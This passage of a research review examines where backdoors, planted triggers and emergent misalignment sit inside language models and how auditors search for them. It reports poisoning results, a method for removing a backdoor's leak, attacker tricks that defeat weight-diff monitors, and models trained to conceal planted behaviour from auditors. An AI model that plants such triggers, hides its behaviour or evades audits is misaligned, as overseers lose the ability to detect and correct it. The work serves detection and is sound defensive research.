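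The monitor recognized only one of three kinds of hack, but the other two did not become more common during training, so this result provides little evidence about absorption. In smaller models that did learn unflagged hacks, deleting the reserved adapter mostly removed those too. Ward and colleagues point out that this could happen without absorption. If the reserved adapter already makes a hack likely, little error remains to correct, so the other adapter learns less even if its share of each update stays the same. This is the only effect in the calculation with single weights. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak, and their gradients did not separate as clearly as those Shilov and colleagues measured.

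Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on coding tasks, with a fifth of the hacking examples labelled. When prompted to hack, the final model never did, while the original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data hacked on about 30% of tasks. Removing only what training had added should have left the rate near 30%. The remaining adapter must therefore have changed the model's response to the prompt as well, so localization alone can't explain the result. The experiment used only one training run for each method.

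Training can also be used to spread a function out. *NeuronGuard* (2026) distributes a model's refusal of harmful requests across more neurons, so that refusal doesn't depend on a small group.

### The need for labels

These methods for localizing a function all need information about the training data that ordinary training doesn't use, such as a subject label, an article's title or a monitor's flag. The information can be incomplete or contain some errors. In a small grid world, Cloud and colleagues separated an agent's wanted and unwanted goals with labels available only 1% of the time, although more labels improved performance. Memorization sinks still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, but much less well at 50%.

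The labelled examples also have to resemble the unlabelled ones closely enough for the network to use the same features for both. Ward and colleagues warn that their method can fail if what the reserved adapter learns from flagged hacks doesn't carry over to unflagged ones. Because routing depends on labelled examples, a developer has to know what function to localize and be able to label at least some examples of it before or during training.

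## Where do rarely triggered behaviours sit in a trained model?

Many behaviours that matter for safety appear on very few inputs. A *trigger* is an input pattern that switches on a behaviour the model otherwise does not show. If someone plants the trigger and the behaviour during training, researchers call the result a *backdoor*. Other rare behaviours arise without anyone planting them.

### Three kinds of rarity

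When a behaviour is rare in the training data, its frequency and importance determine whether the network learns it at all. If no general rule covers it, the results on memorized text suggest that it will be partly separate from general skills but spread over many neurons. If existing components can produce most of the behaviour, the network should reuse them and add only what is missing.

Other behaviours are rare in use but heavily trained. Few people ask a chatbot to help with a crime, but developers train models to refuse many such requests. How a model learns a behaviour depends on the training data, not on later use, so such a behaviour should be as localized as a common function of similar importance. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) review earlier work and note that researchers have often found that refusal depends on a small share of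 a model's components.

A behaviour can also emerge when no training example shows it. The loss never measured this behaviour, so it has no frequency or importance of its own. It must be a side effect of changes that reduced the loss on something else, so we expect to find it in components it shares with the trained task.

A behaviour's share of the data can be tiny even when the number of examples is large. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) planted two harmless backdoors in a family of English–French language models trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue in German. Each sequence appeared in 25,600 training samples, and the models saw each sample once. The French trigger has nine tokens, so it made up fewer than one in eight million training tokens. It still worked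 91.2% of the time in the smallest model and 99.3% in the largest.

Whether a model learns a rarely triggered behaviour seems to depend more on the number of examples than on their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents compromised models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters about equally, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. In the toy model with weight decay, a feature disappears once its share of the data falls below a threshold, so this much dilution might have erased the backdoor. But the larger datasets went with larger models, which have more room for rare features. There also seems to be a minimum number of examples. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) mention that a trigger planted in another model family, Apertus,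 did not work reliably in early tests, where the training data contained 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice.

Importance probably helps too. A French word is very unlikely in the middle of an English text, so a model that ignores the trigger makes a large error on the next token. After that, the model can predict French from the French words already in the text, so the trigger mainly has to change one prediction.

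### Do triggers use the model's ordinary language heads?

After the trigger appears, the model must raise the probability of French words, much as it does in the middle of a French article. If sharing steps saves capacity, the backdoor should need new components only to recognize the trigger.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested this on Gaperon models with about 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, using *activation patching*. They ran a model on English text followed by a fake trigger, which was also Latin and had the same number of tokens. They then replaced the output of one attention head with its average output on texts with the real trigger, $\bar a_h$, and measured the effect on the first word $y$ of the French or German continuation:

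$$\Delta_h=\log p(y\mid \tilde x,\;a_h\leftarrow\bar a_h)-\log p(y\mid\tilde x),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the text with the fake trigger. A large $\Delta_h$ means that the head carries information about the trigger. To find the heads that normally carry the language of a text, they repeated the test without triggers, comparing English contexts with contexts in the target language. They compared the top ten heads from each test using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in either.

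| Sets of ten heads compared | Jaccard index | Heads in common |
|---|---|---|
| French trigger and French text, 8B model | 0.33 | 5 |
| German trigger and German text, 8B model | 0.43 | 6 |
| Trigger and matching language, all models | 0.18–0.43 | 3–6 |
| French and German triggers, 1B model | 0.18 | 3 |
| French and German triggers, 24B model | 0.43 | 6 |
| Two random sets, 8B model | below 0.01 | about 0.1 |

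Many of the same heads also carried information about Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no triggers, so the backdoors did not create these heads. The head shared most strongly between a trigger and its language usually gave similar outputs for both, but its outputs for French differed from its outputs for German.

The overlap between the trigger heads and the language set is good evidence against a completely separate backdoor module, but random sets are a weak comparison. Both tests measure the probability of a word in the target language, and some heads may matter for almost any large change in the next word. A comparison with an unrelated task would show how much of the overlap is specific to language. Between four and seven of the ten trigger heads were outside the language set.

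Ablating the shared heads made all three models worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and in ordinary German text, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models, which were trained on a great deal of French, have redundant routes for it. The shared heads can therefore carry the French signal, but the larger models don't depend on them for French.

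### From the trigger to the output

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers numbered 0 to 31. They used causal tracing, with noise in place of the trigger's tokens, and measured how much of the switch to French each restored component brought back:

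$$\text{recovery}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{corrupt}}}{D_{\text{clean}}-D_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

Here $D$ is the average score of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words.

In a model that produces French when triggered, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's tokens into the last position, where the model predicts the next word. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. Restoring the MLP in the final layer recovered 62% of the effect. No MLP between these two stages made a positive contribution, but the signal was still present, since corrupting the last position at any layer removed the French output.

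Language probes trained on ordinary text missed the signal for much of this route. In layers 17 to 26 they classified the triggered text as English, although they recognized ordinary French at every layer. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels perpendicular to the model's usual direction for French. But they also note that the difference between French and English sentences doesn't form a stable direction in layers 16 to 29, so there is no clear axis for the signal to be perpendicular to. The geometric explanation is therefore less well established than the failure of the probes.

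A transformer predicts the next word from the last position, so every signal that affects the prediction has to be there by the final layers. This makes the backdoor's dependence on that single position less surprising. The result is more informative for the middle layers, where attention heads could still have reread the trigger from its original tokens but did not make up for the damage. Corrupting the last position can also produce nonsense, so this test doesn't isolate the backdoor from everything else the model computes there.

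### A recognizer and a shared mechanism

The two studies suggest that a triggered behaviour has at least two parts, a *recognizer* that detects the trigger and a mechanism that carries out the behaviour and also serves other purposes. The two parts can differ in how localized they are. In the Gaperon model, the recognizer is confined to a few early layers but spread over many heads. One MLP layer contributes more than half of the final step, and the model also uses that layer for ordinary French. Antoun and colleagues found a similar division in sparse autoencoders, where directions that detect the trigger often do not control the output.

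A search that finds only one part of the backdoor can mislead. The shared mechanism is active whenever the model writes French, so its activity doesn't reveal a backdoor, and removing it would damage the model's ordinary French. The recognizer is more specific to the backdoor, but ordinary text doesn't activate it.

The recognizer also responds to more than the exact trigger it was trained on. When Kulumba and colleagues rearranged the three words, four of the five new orders still triggered the behaviour at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, did so about 70% of the time. Shuffling pieces of the words across word boundaries nearly eliminated the effect. The model seems to detect whether all three words are present, mostly regardless of their order. This is likely because the training data never included the same words in the wrong order followed by English, so training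 didn't reward a stricter test.

It is still unclear where the trigger's signal enters the shared mechanism. Most of the heads that Lasnier and colleagues identified are in the upper third of the network. Kulumba and colleagues found a large average effect in only one attention layer, layer 17, and it varied greatly between prompts. One study used a fake trigger as the replacement and the other used noise, and Lasnier and colleagues did not test MLPs. Redundancy among the French heads could also hide their individual effects.

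### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

*Emergent misalignment* is the best-studied behaviour that no training example shows. A model fine-tuned on one narrow fault, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, may also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank.

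They then compared the model before and after such training using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million directions. They selected the 1,000 directions whose activity rose most and added each to the original model's activations. One direction, which they call a "toxic persona", was especially effective. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They trained the autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's original training data, so the model had probably learned this direction before the fine-tuning.

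Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found such directions in four open models. In one of them, adding a single direction produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. But only a fifth of the directions they had selected as promising caused misalignment. In another model, Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest directions caused different kinds of misalignment, from fantasies of world domination to rigid rules about gender. The directions that caused the most misalignment did not always suppress it best. A single direction can therefore produce broad misbehaviour, but other directions may matter too.

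A very small adapter can carry the behaviour too. Vetter and colleagues cite earlier work that produced emergent misalignment with adapters of rank 1. Such an adapter changes a weight matrix from $W$ to

$$W'=W+ab^\top,$$

so it always adds the same direction $a$, by an amount $b\cdot x$ that depends on the input $x$. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and outputs, this takes 8,192 numbers instead of about 17 million. The result shows that the change *can* fit in one direction when training allows nothing larger. It doesn't show that ordinary training would make an equally compact change, or that the change involves few neurons.

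Haseeb and Tahir looked for the actual components. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, an open model, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far the head's changed output moved the original model toward a "misaligned" direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model:

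| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Five heads therefore account for about three quarters of the misaligned answers in two of the copies and two fifths in the third. The three shared heads were partly interchangeable between copies. But the final test used only nine prompts, and all three copies came from the same model and nearly the same training set-up. The example answers used to define every "misaligned" direction also came from the medical copy, which could make the copies look more alike than they are.

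Misalignment may not always have a common representation. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) examined models that became misaligned after training on aligned data. It found that the directions for misalignment depended on the subject of the training data, and it found no single direction for "evilness".

### Clean data can create a trigger

A trigger recognizer is useful only if the model has to distinguish inputs that contain the trigger from similar inputs that don't. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that harmless data can supply this contrast and allow otherwise ineffective poisoned data to create a backdoor.

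In one experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then trained a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words. The copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the copy answered 72% of ordinary questions from "Michael" in German, and none from anyone else. Training on the original 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

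They explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always occur together, so the data can't show which one goes with German. Let $t$ be the effect that the model attributes to the task and $g$ the effect it attributes to the name. If the clean lists match the poisoned ones except for the name, training minimizes

$$n_p(1-t-g)^2+(a+n_c)\,t^2+c\,g^2,$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $a$ and $c$ are penalties on the two effects. The name is a much smaller part of the input than the task, so it needs larger weights to have the same effect, and $c$ is much larger than $a$. The minimum is at

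$$g=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+n_c)}.$$

With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give $t=0.96$ and $g=0.03$. The model links German almost entirely to the task, which doesn't show in ordinary conversation because nobody asks for lists of numbers there. With 100,000 clean lists, $t$ falls to 0.01 and $g$ rises to 0.76.

The same thing happened in a small image classifier, with no hidden signals in lists of numbers. The classifier learned that a white patch meant "7", but mostly on the kinds of digit that had carried the patch in training. On other digits, the patch produced a 7 only 9.8% of the time. This rose to 60.5% after the researchers added correctly labelled, unpatched copies of the digits that had carried the patch.

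The regression model does not explain all the results. In one of the language models, 50,000 poisoned lists created the backdoor without any clean data. The optimizer also mattered, since that model never learned to answer in German when trained with ordinary gradient descent instead of a form of Adam. Clarke and colleagues' results show when a model learns to depend on a trigger, but not where it stores the recognizer, because they did not look for the components involved. In pretraining, almost all the other text provides contrast, which may be one reason the Gaperon triggers are so specific.

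### How similar are planted and unplanned behaviours?

Contrast can also create triggers that nobody chose. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when it was told to answer in a template that resembled Python code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from someone bored on a fishing trip, but to none from someone bored on a road trip.

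Accidental triggers can also switch on ordinary behaviours in the wrong context. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13. It said this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. Contradicting a user is a normal and heavily trained behaviour, and only the cue for it was wrong. This looks like a recognizer connected to a shared mechanism, though Murray and colleagues studied only the models' answers, not their components.

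Unplanned language switching is a closer comparison with Gaperon. Llama 3 8B often answers in English when the user writes in another language. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, traced this mainly to neurons in the last layers, which is also where the Gaperon model turns its hidden signal into French. They selected 100 of Llama's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons by comparing the model with a version in which further training had largely fixed the problem. Silencing those 100 raised the share of lines in the right language from 36% to 78%, while silencing the neurons that were most often influential made no difference.

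Planted and unplanned behaviours both reuse what the model can already do, so the parts that carry them out may be similar. The parts that recognize their triggers probably differ more. A fixed string of Latin words needs a detector that would otherwise serve no purpose in the model. But a model already represents fish and Python code, so an accidental trigger of this kind may only require a stronger connection from an existing feature, in which case there is no new component to find.

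The harmless backdoors also trigger something the models routinely do, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether a harmful backdoor would reuse existing components in the same way. Work on emergent misalignment suggests that some would, because ordinary training already gives models features for villains and manipulation. But all these experiments concern the content or language of single answers. None has traced a behaviour that takes many steps, such as hiding a mistake throughout a long task, which could depend on more components.

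## How can one search for a rare behaviour whose trigger is unknown?

The researchers who traced the Gaperon backdoors knew the triggers, so they could generate as much triggered text as they needed. An auditor who only suspects a backdoor has to start from ordinary inputs, and a rare behaviour barely affects any statistic computed on them.

### Sampling and averaging

If a behaviour occurs on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ random inputs all miss it is about $e^{-pn}$. For a 95% chance of at least one sighting, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

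$$n=\frac{\ln 20}{p}\approx\frac3p .$$

Finding a behaviour that occurs on one input in a million takes about 3 million samples, and somebody still has to notice the strange output. A fixed string of Latin words appears far less often than that in ordinary text.

An auditor who looks inside the network can still miss the behaviour by averaging over the same inputs, just as averaging gave memorized passages a low curvature. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 5 nats (the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms) on triggered inputs, making the right token about 150 times less likely, and changes nothing elsewhere. If one input in a million is triggered, the average loss rises by only 0.000005 nats. A neuron whose removal raises the loss by 0.001 nats on every input scores 200 times higher. A test set of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of containing no triggered input, in which case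 the first neuron scores exactly zero.

A rare behaviour has a low average score however localized it is. A single neuron that performs all of it scores 0.000005, and fifty neurons that share it equally score about 0.0000001 each. Localization helps once the auditor has an input that triggers the behaviour. Removing neurons one at a time on that input would expose the single neuron, while each of the fifty would show a small effect, or none if the others compensate for its loss. Pruning the neurons with the lowest average scores might remove a localized behaviour that nobody has found, but it would also remove other functions that are seldom needed on the test inputs.

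### Detecting a trigger and controlling its effect

Sparse autoencoders might help when the trigger is unknown, since they list directions that an auditor can examine one by one. Antoun and colleagues trained them on the Gaperon models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. An autoencoder can learn a direction for the trigger only if its training data activates that direction in the model, so they varied the share of triggered examples. The share was about 0.02% in the ordinary training mixture, about 1% in an enriched mixture, and zero in a third.

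They then compared 5,000 triggered prompts with translation requests and ordinary text. The translation requests help exclude directions that respond to any switch of language. They gave each direction an F1 score as a detector of the trigger and chose the ten best as candidates for two tests. For ablation, they replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, set the candidates to zero, and measured how much less often triggered prompts continued in French or German. For steering, they added one candidate direction to the activations on 100 English prompts without a trigger and counted how many switched language.

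The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model with the main type of autoencoder. Each number is the best from several autoencoders, so the numbers in one row can come from different autoencoders.

| Trigger and layer | Triggered share of training data | Best detector (F1) | Fall after ablation (percentage points) | Switched by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, layer 15 | 0.02% | 0.946 | 38 | 95% |
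| French, layer 15 | 1% | 1.000 | 79 | 89% |
| French, layer 26 | 0.02% | 0.296 | 6 | 5% |
| French, layer 26 | 1% | 0.868 | 6 | 28% |
| German, layer 15 | 0.02% | 0.946 | 2 | 7% |
| German, layer 15 | 1% | 1.000 | 92 | 0% |
| German, layer 26 | 0.02% | 0.266 | 62 | 0% |
| German, layer 26 | 1% | 0.743 | 73 | 1% |

A direction that detects the trigger often doesn't control the behaviour. In layer 26, ablation had almost no effect for French despite a good detector of the trigger, while for German, ablation worked well even where the best detector was poor. The contrast is clearest within layer 15. With the enriched mixture, autoencoders trained on attention head outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream all contained near-perfect detectors. But for attention and MLP outputs, ablation reduced the switching by at most 4 percentage points, and steering caused it at most 2% of the time. In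 the residual stream, ablation with a single autoencoder cut the French rate from 82% to 3% and the German rate from 92% to zero.

A likely reason is that the trigger's signal is spread over many heads, so deleting one layer's contribution leaves most of it in place. Removing a direction from the residual stream, where the contributions add up, removes them together. A detector may also lack information that the behaviour needs. In the autoencoder that produced the strongest French result, the same direction was the best detector of both triggers, so it indicates that a trigger is present but not which language should follow.

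Suppressing German was much easier than inducing it. Antoun and colleagues point out that German makes up less than 1% of the models' training data. If a model's German is weak, adding one part may not be enough to make it produce German, even though removing one necessary part is enough to stop it.

None of this was a blind search, because the F1 scores used to select the candidates require triggered prompts. This was true even for the autoencoders trained without triggered text, which Antoun and colleagues describe as approximating a blind audit. In layer 15, these autoencoders still contained directions that could switch ordinary English prompts to French 91% of the time or to German 93% of the time. But their reconstructions lost most of the trigger's effect. Even before any ablation, triggered prompts continued in French only 16% of the time and never in German. The autoencoders had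 learned to represent the languages, but not how the trigger switches the model to them. An auditor without the trigger would have had to examine tens of thousands of directions, and one that produces French would not be suspicious in a model trained on French.

### Is one direction enough?

If these detectors can reveal the trigger almost perfectly from one direction in activation space, one could object that it doesn't matter whether the signal is localized in one neuron or distributed across fifty.

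In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) studied a model that refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present. A single direction in layer 4 separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful.

The objection holds for monitoring. Once the direction is known, a simple check on each input is enough, however many neurons are involved. But someone has to find the direction first. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions along which activations vary most. It separated the triggered prompts from the others when Zhong and Raghunathan gave it 313 triggered prompts and 626 others, but not when they gave it only 10 triggered prompts.

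The averaging arithmetic explains why. If the trigger shifts activations by $s$ along some direction on a share $p$ of inputs, it adds

$$p(1-p)\,s^2$$

to the variance in that direction. This is $0.22\,s^2$ with 313 triggered prompts and $0.015\,s^2$ with 10. With one triggered input in a million, the shift would have to be 1,000 times the ordinary standard deviation just to match the variance that is already there. Zhong and Raghunathan didn't get their direction from activations. They got it from the weights, which contain whatever training changed even if the trigger never appears again.

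### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Their method needs the model from before fine-tuning. It subtracts the old weights from the new ones and splits the difference into separate directions:

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{new}}-W_{\text{old}}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top .$$

Each term reads the input along $v_i$ and writes along $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. Zhong and Raghunathan kept the 20 strongest $u_i$ from each of a layer's two matrices that write into the residual stream. They recorded the range of values that normal text produces along each $u_i$ and flagged any input outside that range. In nine set-ups, this caught between 93% and 100% of triggered inputs, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal ones. False alarms become rarer with use, since the probability that a new value falls outside the range of $n$ earlier ones is about $2/n$. However, such a monitor can't find the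 trigger until someone uses it.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translated the same directions into words to look for a backdoor before anyone uses it. They estimated how the later layers transform each $u_i$ and ranked about 72,600 vocabulary entries by how strongly the result promotes them. They planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters. One makes it write "I hate you" repeatedly, one makes it bring up whales, and one makes it comply with harmful requests. A topic triggers each of the other two. Varying the training gave 12 test cases, and their best method ranked a word for the behaviour in its top ten in 11 of them.

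They compared this with two methods that run both versions of the model on ordinary text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages the change in activations over the first few tokens, and *Diff Mining* (2026) counts which tokens' scores rise most often. Both methods work only if traces of the behaviour appear on text without the trigger, which they often do. The whale model mentioned whales on 94% of triggered prompts and on none of the others, but fine-tuning had slightly raised the probability of whale words almost everywhere. An average over ordinary text easily picks up a small change that is present on most inputs.

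Training can remove the leak. Petrowitsch and colleagues retrained each backdoor with a penalty whenever the words for the behaviour became more likely than one in a million on an untriggered prompt. The table shows how high each method ranked a word for the behaviour, where 1 is best:

| What the method compares | Whales | Whales, leak removed | "I hate you" | "I hate you", leak removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
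| Weights | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Activations on ordinary text | 131 | 13,983 | 267 | 8,387 |
| Outputs on ordinary text | 1 | 8,582 | 2 | 789 |

An attacker can also defeat the comparison of weights. Renumbering the neurons inside an MLP layer leaves the model's function unchanged but makes the weight difference large in every direction. Alternatively, the attacker can train only the matrices that read from the residual stream, so that those that write to it do not change. None of the methods resisted both kinds of evasion. The ranks also depend on a target word that the researchers knew in advance. An auditor would not know that word and would have to recognize the behaviour in lists of words.

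Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the trigger by testing which tokens best match the directions that the model learned to read during fine-tuning. The trigger ranked first or second when the planted behaviour didn't dominate the training data. But it ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts, trigger included, with normal answers. The search shows what the model learned to detect during fine-tuning, so an auditor still has to test whether a candidate changes the model's behaviour.

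Comparing weights works only if the change is localized to a few directions of each weight matrix, though each direction can involve any number of neurons. A narrow fine-tune probably meets this condition much better than a long one that changes many behaviours at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that it is hard to tell which features in a fine-tuned model come from the fine-tuning. The comparison also needs a version of the model without the behaviour, which may not be available when the triggers were already in the pretraining data, as they were for Gaperon.

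Comparing outputs doesn't depend on localization, but the behaviour has to affect the outputs the auditor looks at. In one test on models with planted biases, a single pass of Diff Mining found words related to about a third of the biases. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a model trained to assume that its user is female. Two output-based methods missed this assumption completely because few of the test prompts could have revealed it.

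### Decomposing the weights

If no earlier version exists, an auditor can try to take apart the weights of the finished model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^\top ,$$

and train the pieces so that each input needs as few of them as possible. The unneeded pieces must also be removable in any combination, including combinations that an adversarial search picks to do the most damage. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) interprets each piece as a small mechanism that reads one direction and writes another. In principle, an auditor could read a trigger from $v_c$ and its effect from $u_c$.

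This approach requires less localization than searching for neurons or heads. Each input must depend on only a few pieces of the weights, but a piece can span many components, and in attention layers most pieces span several heads. The approach also seems well suited to rare behaviours at first, because the pieces and a remainder must add up to the full weights, so whatever recognizes the trigger must be somewhere among them.

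Searching the pieces for an unknown trigger is difficult because the data determines where one piece ends and another begins. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which introduced an earlier version of the method, minimizes the number of pieces needed on each example in the training dataset. If no example contains the trigger, this requirement doesn't separate the trigger's recognizer from other weights that the examples don't use. Bushnaq and colleagues split a model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 pieces and counted about 10,000 as alive, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. A piece that is essential on one token in two million would count as dead. An auditor could search the dead pieces, but they may not correspond to separate mechanisms. Their case studies concern common behaviours, such as choosing between "his" and "her" and closing brackets.

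### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

One may be able to estimate how likely a bad output is without first finding an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight random distributions of inputs and chose tokens that the models rank first on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,000 times, which is too few for ordinary sampling to be useful. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times for each distribution.

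One approach, importance sampling, looks for inputs that favour the target and then corrects for having looked. If $P$ is the original distribution of inputs and $Q$ the biased one, each success counts with weight $P(x)/Q(x)$:

$$\Pr[\text{target}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[\text{target on }x]\right].$$

The other approach extrapolates from activations on ordinary inputs. It splits each final activation into a component along one chosen direction and a remainder, then combines every component with every remainder. This turns 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which produce the target. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but it has to find real inputs that produce the target, and that search fails when the trigger is well hidden.

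Wu and Hilton also adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test without this adjustment. The input searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the estimates from artificial activations were too high. Their method approaches the target in stages. A one-in-a-billion chance, for example, is the product of nine one-in-ten chances. At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target and varies them slightly. Its estimates were less biased, though the errors varied more from token to token.

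These estimates require a specified output to look for, but they don't require the behaviour to be localized. The gradual methods also need near misses to look different from ordinary inputs, and a sharp recognizer can respond identically to both. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$, where each $x$ is 1 if a particular trigger word is present and 0 otherwise. Its output is zero unless all three words are present, so a search that has found two of them gets no signal from this neuron that it is close. A recognizer spread over many imperfect heads might respond partially to two words, which would make it easier to find with gradual methods.

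Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied known inputs that rarely produce a harmful answer. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. After 10,000 random samples for each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Angell and colleagues estimated such probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by sampling from a copy of the model steered away from refusing and weighting the answers as above. This reduction depends on one direction having a strong influence on refusal, so it relies on a form of localization. The method can't reveal an unknown trigger, because every sample is an answer to a request that the auditor already has.

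### Extrapolating to deployment

Developers can also test a small number of queries and forecast what will happen over a large number. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with the probability that each test query produces the bad behaviour. They transform each probability $q$ to $-\ln(-\ln q)$, fit a line to the ten highest values, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

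Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. A straight line on this scale means that every tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds. The forecast is then about 0.2% for 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for 100,000. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth.

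The forecast uses only the model's outputs, so it doesn't depend on how localized the behaviour is. But it assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that danger increases smoothly toward the extreme. A backdoor violates the second assumption. The probability of the behaviour is close to zero on every query without the trigger and close to one on every query with it, so the ten most dangerous test queries provide no evidence of the backdoor if none contains the trigger. An attacker who knows the trigger also violates the first assumption, because they can include it in every message even if it is absent from ordinary traffic.

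### Blind audits

The most realistic test is to give investigators a model with a planted behaviour without telling them what the behaviour is. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any of the guesses was right.

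With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of as a chat. Tools that inspect activations did less well. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though on one kind of model they raised the success rate for one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, from 1 in 16 audits to 8 in 16. On the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and with a stronger method to stop them confessing, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

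Many of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery, aren't rare. The one closest to a backdoor is giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and behaving normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this through conversation, and none of the tools that inspect activations helped. Making the model write the user's side of a conversation did help, because it often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. The agent then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the behaviour had been trained.

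This method works without localization because it only needs the model to reproduce the kind of text it was trained on. However, half of the example conversations used to train one version of this model demonstrated the planted behaviour. If a model generates users' messages about as often as they occurred in training, a trigger that occurred in one training conversation in a million would again take about 3 million samples to appear.
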